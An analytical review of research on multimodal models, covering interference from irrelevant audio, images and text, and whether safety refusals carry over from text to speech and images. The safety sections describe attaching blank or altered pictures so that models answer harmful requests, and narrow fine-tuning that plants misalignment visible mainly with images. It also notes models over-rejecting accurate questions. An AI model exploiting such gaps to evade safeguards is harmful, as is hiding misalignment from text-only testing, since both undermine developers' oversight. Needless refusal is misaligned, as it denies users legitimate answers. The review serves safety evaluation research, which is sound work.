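The voice model's own ability is hard to judge from OpenAI's published results. GPT-Live did much better than Advanced Voice Mode on GPQA, a test of expert-level science, but with GPT-5.5 working in the background. The later customer-service results also come from GPT-Live paired with Astra. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that the voice models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence, but doesn't give the scores.

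Developers could measure T2 and T3 themselves by instructing GPT-Live not to hand questions over and asking it the same questions in text and in speech. Measuring forgetting would also require T1, the score of the text model that GPT-Live began from, but OpenAI has not said whether there was such a model or, if so, which one.

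## Input tests: what an extra or conflicting modality does

An input test keeps one model fixed and changes only its input. This is simpler than comparing a speech model with the text model behind it, which requires access to both. If adding a recording of rain to a written question makes the model's answer worse, this is cross-modal interference, in which content in one modality worsens a trained model's handling of another. It happens while the model is running, unlike modality competition, which happens during training.

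### Irrelevant sound during a text question

In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) tested six open speech models, including Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, on written questions that need no sound: arithmetic problems, science questions and a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each question came either alone or with five seconds of silence, five seconds of quiet noise, or a recorded sound such as rain, music or an animal call. The study had no separate test with speech, so we can learn little from it about the effect of background conversation.

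Li and colleagues report small drops in accuracy across all the models and benchmarks. The drops were larger on the exam and smaller in larger models. The smallest version of Qwen2.5-Omni, with 3 billion parameters, scored 79.15% on arithmetic with or without the silence. But the silence changed whether its answer was right on 10.2% of the problems, about half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong.

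If I is the share of answers that changed in this way and Δ is the change in accuracy, then

newly right = (I + Δ) / 2 and newly wrong = (I − Δ) / 2.

Adding noise to Phi-4-Multimodal's input lowered its accuracy on science questions by 4.4 percentage points. The noise changed whether the model was correct on 16.6% of the questions: 10.5% went from right to wrong, and 6.1% went from wrong to right.

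Silence can affect a model because the encoder turns it into vectors, as it does any other recording. The presence of a recording may matter more than its content. Adding silence to arithmetic questions changed 10.2% of the small Qwen model's answers, but replacing the silence with noise changed only 5.7%. Some of this instability may have little to do with sound, since any small change to the input can alter a long calculation. Adding a blank line to the written question would be a useful control.

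The researchers also varied the length of the silence and noise from 1 to 30 seconds, and tested noise at three amplitudes, each 10 times the one before. Longer and louder recordings lowered accuracy and changed more answers.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely tokens more often, also increased the number of changed answers. This is weaker evidence of interference, because answers vary at a high temperature even when the input stays the same. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, two runs on identical input will give different answers about 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

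One attempted remedy was to tell the model to focus on the text or audio that contained useful information, but this had small and inconsistent effects. The other was to generate eight answers and take the most common one. This raised accuracy and made answers more stable, but it took about eight times as much computation and did not always reduce the harm from irrelevant sound. The table shows Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy on science questions.

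| | No audio | Silence | Noise | Recorded sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 78.8% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 75.4% |
| Most common of eight answers | 83.7% | 79.6% | 77.4% | 76.2% |

Recorded sounds lowered the model's score by 3.4 points when it gave one answer and by 7.5 points when it took a vote among eight. Voting cancels out random errors, but it can't help when the sound leads the model to the same wrong answer most of the time.

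A cascade could avoid this problem if its speech recogniser returned an empty transcript for rain or silence, but recognisers such as Whisper sometimes output sentences that nobody spoke.

Irrelevant images can also interfere with text questions. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models by attaching an unrelated photograph or a plain black or white rectangle to written questions, which noticeably lowered the models' scores. Adding false descriptions to questions about images lowered scores far more, which is less surprising because a false description is evidence for a wrong answer.

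### Irrelevant text during a question about an image

In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions about images and added a random Wikipedia sentence after each question. In one version, they introduced the sentence as a caption "possibly related to the image".

The introduction greatly reduced the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model from Alibaba. On a benchmark with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, its accuracy was 87.6% without the extra sentence and 87.8% with it, but 60.1% when the introduction came first. With the introduction, it answered "yes" to only 21.1% of the questions where that was correct, down from 90.6%. The other models usually shifted towards "no" as well, though LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, shifted towards "yes" on one benchmark.

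To describe the shift, Wang and colleagues used the margin between the two answers,

m = log P(yes) − log P(no).

A positive margin means that the model prefers "yes". They found that the margin with the irrelevant text, m′, was roughly an affine function of the original margin, which means that the text multiplied the margin by one number and added another:

m′ ≈ a × m + b.

For LLaVA on questions about whether an object is in the picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. If the model starts with a margin of 1.5, which is an 82% probability of "yes" when "yes" and "no" are the only answers, the new margin is 0.55 × 1.5 − 1.05 = −0.225. That is a 44% probability of "yes", so the answer changes to "no". The answer stays "yes" only if the original margin is above 1.05 / 0.55 = 1.91, which is a probability of about 87%.

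The researchers suggest that this pattern comes from the network's attention weights. These add up to 1, so extra text takes a share of them away from the image and the question. If λ is the share that remains, and m(text) is the margin that the extra text would produce by itself, then

m′ ≈ λ × m + (1 − λ) × m(text).

In the LLaVA example, λ would be 0.55, and the extra text would pull the margin towards about −2.3. This explanation treats a network with many layers as if it had one, and Wang and colleagues don't claim it is complete. Attention weights also add up to 1 in a text-only model, so if the explanation is right, this kind of distraction doesn't require mixed training.

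Irrelevant text seems to push a model towards particular answer words, which complicates the idea that it makes the model less certain about what an image shows. When the researchers asked LLaVA for "True" or "False" rather than "Yes" or "No", the text raised its share of positive answers from 44% to 87% instead of lowering it. The text changed 16.5% of answers when it came after the question, but only 3.7% when it came before. Introducing a caption without supplying one changed 13.5%, so most of the effect came from telling the model to expect a caption.

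These percentages come from comparing the probabilities of the two answers. The paper reports only 2.3% for the answers LLaVA actually wrote in what appears to be the same setting, so this method may overstate how often a user would notice a change.

Distraction can also reduce some errors. When Wang and colleagues asked LLaVA to describe images in detail, adding irrelevant text shortened its average description from 68 words to 16. The share of descriptions that mentioned something not in the picture fell from 33.3% to 9.5%, but the descriptions also left out more of what was there.

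### Removing the sound or the picture

Researchers can also look for interference by taking a modality away. *Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about 500 film clips, each one to five minutes long. One question asks about the colour of a woman's dress when a man faces someone in a maroon polo shirt. The misleading version says the shirt is blue, and the correct response is to choose the option stating that a visual detail in the question is wrong. Other questions contain a false detail about the sound, such as a loud drumbeat in place of a delicate string melody.

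Most of the eight open models almost never objected to false details. OmniVinci, for example, answered 75.4% of the accurate visual questions correctly but caught only 6.6% of the false visual details. Qwen3-Omni caught 72.8%, but it also rejected many accurate questions and answered only 40.6% of all the accurate ones correctly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved similarly, catching 94.0% of the false visual details and answering 50.2% of the accurate questions correctly.

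The researchers then tested the open models on false visual details without the sound, and on false audio details without the video. The table shows how many of the false details the models detected.

| Model | Visual details, with sound → without | Audio details, with video → without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 72.8% → 74.8% | 23.6% → 38.0% |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 16.2% → 22.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 16.0% → 22.2% | 0.6% → 1.6% |
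| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 13.8% → 19.2% | 0.6% → 1.2% |
| OmniVinci | 6.6% → 7.8% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| OLA | 6.8% → 6.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 9.0% → 7.2% | 0.0% → 0.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 9.0% → 4.6% | 6.6% → 0.8% |

Removing the video raised Qwen3-Omni's detection of false audio details by 14.4 points, even though Alibaba claims that training on several modalities did not lower the model's benchmark scores. Removing the sound raised Qwen2.5-Omni's detection of false visual details by 6.2 points. MiniCPM-o 2.6 got worse in both tests, so it apparently used the sound to check visual details and the video to check audio ones. Three of the eight models changed by less than two points in both tests, and the eight share no single pattern.

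The comparison covers only misleading questions, so a model that became more likely to reject any question would also score higher. This is a particular concern for Qwen3-Omni, which already rejected too many accurate questions. Many of the audio questions also mention something visible, such as a man in a suit, which the model can't confirm without the video. Testing the accurate questions without video too would show whether Qwen3-Omni had become better at detecting false details about the audio or more likely to reject every question.

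### A mismatch that does not reach the answer

A model might accept a false detail in a question because it didn't detect the mismatch, or because it detected the mismatch and answered anyway. To find out which, Nguyen and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's hidden states to predict whether the question contains a false detail. For visual details, the probe was right 83% to 86% of the time in six of the models, but those models had caught at most 16.2% of the false visual details when answering.

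Some of the probe's success came from the wording of the questions. A classifier given only the words was right 73.4% of the time on visual details and 71.4% on audio details. The researchers therefore removed everything the wording could predict from the hidden states and retrained the probe. It was still right 77% to 81% of the time on visual details in the same six models, which is good evidence that the models represent the mismatch between the question and the picture.

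For audio details, the new probe was right only 66% to 70% of the time. Always guessing "accurate" would be right 67% of the time, because the data contained two accurate questions for every misleading one. The evidence that models represent a mismatch without acting on it is therefore much stronger for pictures than for sound.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, as with the user's voice in Moshi's hidden states. To test whether such information could be useful, the researchers had a probe raise the scores of the two "detail is incorrect" options whenever it predicted a false detail. The models' average accuracy across accurate and misleading questions rose from 38.0% to 53.0%, but seven of the eight models got worse on accurate questions. When the researchers limited this loss to 3 points, the average gain was 9.9 points.

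This second probe could also use the wording of the question, so part of the gain may not depend on the visual or audio input. Repeating the adjustment with a probe given only the question would measure that part.

Warning the models that a detail might be wrong had mixed results. It raised Qwen2.5-Omni's detection of false visual details from 16.0% to 40.8%, but lowered its accuracy on questions that described the visuals correctly from 64.4% to 58.4%. Most of the other models improved much less. Since a one-sentence warning more than doubled Qwen2.5-Omni's detection rate, the model had some ability to detect false details that it did not normally use. One possible reason is that developers train these models mostly on questions that describe the clip correctly, so they get little practice at objecting. Nguyen and colleagues propose training on examples where the correct response is to reject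 the question.

### A cat labelled "DOG"

Conflicting information can also appear within a single picture. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed seven commercial models a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written over it and told them to "Name the animal you see". In 50 trials each, six models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered "Dog" every time. Grok 4 Fast answered "Cat" 12 times and "Dog" 38 times in English, but always "Dog" in Chinese.

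Zheng and colleagues interpret this as text overriding visual content. But the instruction is ambiguous, because it doesn't say whether to name the animal in the drawing or the one in the label. A model might recognise the cat and assume the question is about the label. The researchers also told the models to give only a final answer, which kept them from pointing out the conflict. Asking the models to name the animal in the drawing and ignore the writing would be a fairer test of whether they can see the cat.

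It is also debatable whether this is a conflict between modalities, because the drawing and the word both reach the model through its image input. Typing "DOG" in the user's message instead would show whether it matters how the label arrives. The 50 trials can measure how consistently a model responds to this drawing, but not how the model would respond to a photograph or a different label.

### Switching between text and images in a conversation

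Earlier messages can interfere with a new question even if the new question contains nothing misleading. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, gave four models one, three or five solved examples of one task, followed by a question from another. The six tasks ranged from judging film reviews to captioning photographs. The researchers compared each score with the model's score after the same number of examples of the task it was about to do:

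change = 100 × (score after switching − score after the same task) / score after the same task.

Switching from text to images did much more harm than switching from images to text. The table shows the average change after five examples.

| Model | Text examples, then an image question | Image examples, then a text question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −35.5% | −4.5% |
| Gemma-3n | −42.7% | −7.8% |
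| Qwen3-VL | −29.0% | −0.8% |
| Pixtral | −19.0% | −3.2% |

Overall, changing the modality hurt performance more than changing the answer format, and changing whether the task required reasoning hardly mattered. But for GPT-4.1-mini, changing the format was about as harmful as changing the modality. The largest drop, 62.6%, came when GPT-4.1-mini went from three multiple-choice mathematics questions to a short question about an image, which changed the modality, the format and the need for reasoning at once.

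Kawarada and colleagues suggest that after a long stretch of text, a model keeps focusing on text and neglects the image. But part of the drop may simply be due to correct answers that were longer than the scoring expected. In one of their examples of errors, a model that had just worked through mathematics questions correctly replied "Yes, the leaves are large." when the expected answer was "yes". For one set of image questions, GPT-4.1-mini's answers averaged 1.69 words after examples of the same task and 3.69 words after the mathematics questions.

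The baseline also makes switching look worse, because examples of the same task show the model what kind of answer to give. Suppose a model scores 50 with no examples, 70 after examples of the same task, and 49 after examples of another task. The formula gives a change of −30%, although the unrelated examples lowered the score by only one point compared with no examples. The researchers chose this baseline to keep the length of the conversation the same, but a further test with no earlier messages would separate interference from the loss of helpful examples.

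### Distraction in text alone

Irrelevant text distracts language models even without images or sounds. As Wang and colleagues note, Jia and Liang found in 2017 that distracting sentences could mislead models answering questions about a passage, and Shi and colleagues found a similar weakness in large language models in 2023. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that irrelevant text in a prompt can change a model's answers while its average accuracy stays steady, the same pattern that silence produced in Qwen2.5-Omni.

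Irrelevant text can lower a model's scores considerably, even without a second modality in the input. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8% on a collection of text tasks. Adding random documents lowered this to 70.8%, and a random chat history lowered it to 62.5%. Gemini also handles images and sound, so this result doesn't show how it would have behaved without mixed training.

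Text-only models vary in how easily irrelevant text distracts them. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) describes a test in which models had to follow four steps of logic while ignoring irrelevant rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b solved every problem even with 128 irrelevant rules in the prompt, while deepseek-r1:14b's accuracy fell to 65% with 64. A multimodal model that is easier to distract than some text-only model might therefore have inherited the weakness from the text model its developers started with.

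Training can reduce the interference. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples with irrelevant or misleading additions and penalised them when these additions changed their predictions. The models became more robust and also did better on ordinary multimodal tasks. This suggests that earlier training included too few examples of input that a model should ignore. It does not show that learning several modalities caused the problem, because similar training might also help a text-only model ignore irrelevant text.

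These tests show how a finished model responds to a change in its input, but not which part of its training made it respond that way. To narrow this down, researchers could give Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni the same written questions, with and without irrelevant sentences. If the irrelevant sentences lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy more, something in its additional training made it easier to distract. If they lowered both models' accuracy equally but silent audio still changed Qwen2.5-Omni's answers, the problem would be more specific to audio input. Researchers would still need matched training runs to separate the effect of the audio data from that of the other new training data.

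## Whether safety training and expressed views carry over between modalities

Adding silent audio or an unrelated photograph to a science question can change a model's answer, so it might also change whether the model refuses a harmful request. Many of the post-training examples that teach models to refuse are in text. GPT-4o's refusals carried over well from text to speech, but adding a picture considerably weakened refusals in several open models that developers had adapted to read images.

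### Spoken requests to GPT-4o

OpenAI gave GPT-4o its written safety tests both as text and as synthesised speech, and graded the spoken replies from transcripts. GPT-4o avoided unsafe output 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. It also avoided refusing harmless requests 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio. The second measure is needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first.

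A fall from 95% to 93% means seven unsafe replies per 100 instead of five, which is 40% more. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts. With 500 prompts each in text and audio, the difference could easily be due to chance, but with 5,000 it would almost certainly be real. An appendix to the same system card gives 99% for text and 100% for audio, and OpenAI does not explain why these figures differ from the 95% and 93%. In the appendix, audio did at least as well as text in all six of the more serious categories, which include extremist propaganda and instructions for self-harm.

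A model can have similar failure rates in text and speech but fail on different requests. If 5% of prompts get an unsafe answer in text and 7% do in speech, then between 7% and 12% get one in at least one of the two, depending on how much the failures overlap.

It is also unclear how much of the result is due to transfer. OpenAI concluded that its safety training for text had carried over to audio, but GPT-4o's post-training included audio too, and the company did not say whether that audio contained harmful requests. If it did, the model may have learned some of its spoken refusals directly from audio.

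Real recordings are harder for models to handle than synthesised ones. OpenAI saw "anecdotal evidence" that GPT-4o's safeguards weakened when the recording was poor, noisy or full of echoes, and when someone interrupted the model, but it gave no rates. It found no difference in safety behaviour between users' voices, but it also tested this with synthesised speech. The model might have misheard the noisy requests, or heard them correctly and still failed to refuse. Giving the model transcripts of the same recordings would help show which happened.

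Some weaknesses carried over along with the refusals. Red teamers got GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories, a problem already known from OpenAI's text models. The red teamers worried that falsehoods would be more persuasive when spoken. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness as medium risk in text and low risk in voice. These ratings don't show that speech is less persuasive, because the text study measured opinions on political topics and the voice study measured party preferences.

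A difference between modalities can also be deliberate. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech because it may be more evocative than the same words in text. A test that requires identical behaviour in text and speech would count this policy as a failure.

On VoiceBench, Qwen2.5-Omni refused harmful requests equally well whether they were spoken or written, but LLaMA-Omni did not. A voice model built from a text model that refuses harmful requests therefore won't necessarily refuse the same requests when they are spoken.

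### GPT-Live compared with the older voice mode

OpenAI built two new sets of safety tests for GPT-Live, based on how people use voice models. One set started from recordings that users had agreed to share. For the other, OpenAI generated difficult prompts from its safety policies and converted them to speech. The table shows the share of acceptable replies from Advanced Voice Mode and from GPT-Live-1, the version for paying users.

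| Category | Prompts from users | Synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.76 → 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.90 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Hate | n/a | 0.87 → 1.00 |
| Gore | n/a | 0.61 → 0.97 |

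The new model did much better on most of the synthetic prompts. On users' prompts, it improved clearly in only two categories. Its score for emotional reliance fell, though OpenAI says the fall was not statistically significant. The company points out that real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep pushing for an unsafe answer.

The choice of prompts favours GPT-Live. OpenAI built the user set around cases where the older models had not yet given ideal answers, and aimed the synthetic set at areas where it expected them to do badly. Suppose that two models are equally safe, each giving an acceptable reply to 97% of all prompts, but that they fail on different ones. A tester fills 35% of a new test with prompts that the older model failed and the rest with prompts that it passed 97% of the time. The expected scores are then

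older model: 0.35 × 0 + 0.65 × 0.97 = 0.63

newer model: 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.97 = 0.97.

These match the published scores for synthetic prompts about illicit behaviour, even though neither model in the example is safer. The actual selection was probably weaker, because the company chose the synthetic prompts by subject rather than by individual failure, and many of the same prompts are likely to be difficult for two models from one developer. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, and a score of 0.97 on hard prompts is good in itself. But the size of the increase does not show how much safer GPT-Live is in ordinary use, and the tests may include too few prompts that only the newer model gets wrong.

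OpenAI tested GPT-Live with delegation switched on, so the safety training of the text model behind it could have shaped some of the replies. This setup matches how people use the product, but the results don't show how reliably the voice model refuses by itself.

Neither set of tests compares speech with text. If a text model gave acceptable replies to 99.5% of the same synthetic prompts about illicit behaviour, GPT-Live's 97% would mean six times as many unacceptable replies. If the text model's figure were only 90%, speech would be safer. An improvement from one voice model to the next could occur in either case. To measure transfer, a tester would have to give GPT-Live the same prompts in writing and in speech, with delegation switched off.

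### Why a blank picture can weaken a refusal

Many models that read images began as text models that already refused harmful requests. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that adding even a blank picture can lead such a model to answer a written request it would refuse without the picture.

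A blank picture contains nothing relevant to the request, but the encoder still turns it into vectors, as an audio encoder does with silence. LLaVA-1.5, one of the models in the study, uses 576 vectors per image, often far more than the number of tokens in the question. One hypothesis is that a representation gap causes the problem, meaning that image vectors differ so much from text vectors that they push the model into internal states its safety training did not cover.

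A simplified model of refusal shows how this could happen. Suppose that the model refuses when a score w · h is above 1, where h is its hidden state and w is a direction that safety training has taught it to treat as a sign of harm. If a picture shifts the hidden state by d, the score becomes

w · (h + d) = w · h + w · d.

The model would normally refuse a request with a score of 1.3. If the picture lowers that score by 0.5, to 0.8, the model answers. It would still refuse a request that scores 3, so a blank picture could weaken some refusals without removing them all.

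Yang and colleagues compared the average and spread of image vectors with those of text vectors at every layer of five open models. Models with larger differences between the two tended to give more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71. This is weak evidence by itself, because with only five models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, nearly one time in five.

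Their experiment is more informative, because they changed the gap and measured the effect. To give LLaVA vision, its developers first train only the projector, using captioned images, and then fine-tune the model to follow instructions about images. Yang and colleagues added a penalty to the first stage:

L = L(captions) + α × average of |v − t|²,

where the average covers every pair of an image vector v and a text vector t from the same example, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from one another. The method, called ReGap, adds no examples of refusals.

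The table gives the share of replies that another AI model judged unsafe. The text model is Vicuna, from which LLaVA was built.

| Type of test | Text model | LLaVA | LLaVA with ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful written request with a related photograph | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| Harmful written request with a generated picture | 26.1% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Harmful written request with a specially altered picture | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% |
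| Harmful meaning conveyed by the picture (average of four tests) | 2.1% | 39.3% | 37.7% |
| Average of all seven tests | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% |

On average, ReGap lowered the unsafe rate by 5.6 points, about 15% of the 38-point difference between LLaVA and the text model. The 16.3-point improvement that the researchers emphasise is LLaVA's best result on a single test, which used related photographs. ReGap hardly helped when the picture itself conveyed the harmful meaning. In those cases the model has to recognise a danger that the words don't state, so moving the image vectors closer to text may not be enough.

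Two other models improved more. MiniGPT-4's unsafe rate fell from 54.4% to 30.1% on the three tests it could handle, and ShareGPT4V's average fell from 39.5% to 30.6%. Yang and colleagues trained both on only part of the usual data, so the standard versions might respond differently.

Combining ReGap with a more robust image encoder lowered LLaVA's average to 33.5%, still 2.7 times the text model's rate. These averages do not support the researchers' claim that such combinations match text-only safety on all their tests. ReGap lowered LLaVA's average on ten general benchmarks only from 49.6 to 48.5, so the model's safer answers probably don't come from a general loss of ability.

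MoCa also brings text and images closer together, though its designers did not intend it as a safety measure. It reduced unsafe replies to requests with related photographs by 17.5 points, slightly more than ReGap did, but its average reduction across all seven tests was only 2.4 points. The results from both methods make it likely that the gap contributes to weakened refusals, at least when the danger is in the words and the picture is secondary.

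### Whether the model forgot how to refuse

Visual training might instead erase some of the safety training. In *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Ye, Rong and colleagues attribute much of this damage to catastrophic forgetting. Examples that teach a model to answer questions about pictures often include few refusals. The survey reports that the damage grows when developers update more of the model's parameters.

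If the model has forgotten how to refuse, it should give more unsafe answers even without a picture, whereas a representation gap should weaken its refusals only when a picture is present. As with the speech models on VoiceBench, separating the two effects requires the adapted model's score on text alone. For harmful requests with related photographs, LLaVA's unsafe rate is 42.2 points higher than Vicuna's. Yang and colleagues' main results don't include LLaVA's score without a picture, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from each effect.

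Forgetting cannot explain why a finished model refuses a request sent as text alone but answers it when a blank picture is attached, because the model's weights are the same both times. ReGap added no safety examples that might have restored lost refusals, but it might reduce forgetting indirectly. If image vectors already resemble text vectors, later fine-tuning may need to change the language model less. Most of the loss of refusals remains even with ReGap, so forgetting and the gap between image and text vectors could both contribute.

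A cleaner test would keep the language model frozen, as Freeze-Omni did with speech. Its refusals of text-only requests would then stay unchanged, so any weakening would have to come from the picture. Comparing its refusals with no picture, a blank picture and an ordinary photograph would also show how much the picture's content matters.

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and its results may not apply to newer commercial models. OpenAI reported no risks from GPT-4o's text and vision capabilities beyond those it had described for earlier models, but it gave no scores for refusals with and without pictures.

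### Harmful fine-tuning that shows up mostly with images

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a particular job, and this can undo its safety training even on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. In an earlier experiment, text models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began giving malicious advice about everyday life.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) tested whether the same thing happens with images. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google that reads text and images, on 1,500 photographs of faces paired with questions and racially stereotyped answers. They then asked it 250 questions about everyday photographs and 150 general text-only questions. Another AI model scored each reply from 0 (no problem) to 100 (extremely harmful).

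Fine-tuning raised the model's average score on the image questions from 1.4 to 70.7. Its average on the text questions was 41.2, so the bad behaviour it learned from pictures spread to text, but not completely. The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, and the gap between image and text scores was larger when the LoRA updates had a lower rank. At the lowest rank tested, the model scored 39.1 on image questions and 1.2 on text questions, so a developer who tested it only in text would probably have concluded that nothing was wrong.

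The comparison has two weaknesses. The text and image questions were different, so one set may have given the model more opportunities to say something harmful. The judging model was also told to look for misrepresentations of the image, so an ordinary mistake about a picture could raise the image score in a way that has no equivalent in the text test. In one of the published examples, the fine-tuned model described a skydiving scene that had nothing to do with the photograph, and the reply scored 95.

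Gulati and Raval also scored only the worst of three replies to each question, which makes the scores look worse than a typical reply would. If a model gives a harmful reply 30% of the time, the worst of three will be harmful about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). This choice doesn't explain the trend across LoRA settings, because they report the same trend when they average the three replies. The paper also gives exactly the same result, 39.12 ± 1.51, for the lowest LoRA setting and for a separate experiment in which only 10% of the training examples were harmful. One of the two may be a copying error, which makes the most striking contrast between images and text less certain.

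Part of the difference may arise because the researchers applied LoRA to the vision layers as well as the language layers. A question without a picture doesn't use the vision layers, so whatever the model learned there could affect only its answers about images. The model may also have learned to behave badly when a picture is present, because every harmful example contained one.

To test these explanations, researchers could fine-tune a second copy on text-only harmful examples and give both copies the same questions with and without pictures. If the second copy behaved worse without pictures than with them, the training format would be the likely cause. If, like the first, it behaved worse with pictures, images would seem to bring out harmful behaviour more generally.

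Whatever the cause, a good result on text before release is not enough to show that a fine-tuned model is safe with images. Repairs also need testing with images. When Gulati and Raval fine-tuned the damaged model again on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject, its image score fell from 70.7 to 40.8, still far above the original 1.4.

### Opinions in images and in text

A model may differ between modalities in the opinions it expresses, as well as in what it refuses. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) found political leanings in both the text and the images that ChatGPT produced. Their strength and direction depended on the theme. This does not show that either modality is consistently more opinionated, and an average over many themes could hide leanings in opposite directions.

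A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong claimed that GPT-4o expresses stronger opinions in images than in text. Post-training could cause this difference if its examples included many balanced written answers to sensitive questions but few balanced images.

A picture differs from a written answer in more than modality. In writing, a model can say "it depends" or present two sides at length, while a cartoon usually has to show one situation, with faces and gestures that make it easy to understand. Someone who asks for a comic about an AI model being shut down is also asking for a story, and a frightened robot may be a convention of such stories rather than a view the model would express elsewhere. The person scoring the picture has to infer an opinion from it, which leaves more room for interpretation than a written statement does.

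Asking for the same content in four forms would help separate these possibilities:

1. a direct written answer
2. a written script for a comic
3. the comic as an image
4. an image that contains only a written answer

If the script is as opinionated as the drawn comic, the storytelling format is probably responsible. If the direct answer is more opinionated when it is inside an image than when it is ordinary text, the format can't explain the difference. A more likely cause is that post-training covered text better than images. The scorers should see transcripts of both direct answers so that they don't know which came from an image.

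Such a test would need many questions as well as repeated answers, because pictures from one prompt would show only how GPT-4o responds to that prompt. If 40% of written answers and 60% of images expressed a clear opinion, researchers would need about 95 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The pictures must also come from GPT-4o itself. If a chatbot instead sends a written description to a separate image model, the opinions in the picture may come from the description, the image model or both, and researchers would learn little about mixed training in a single network.
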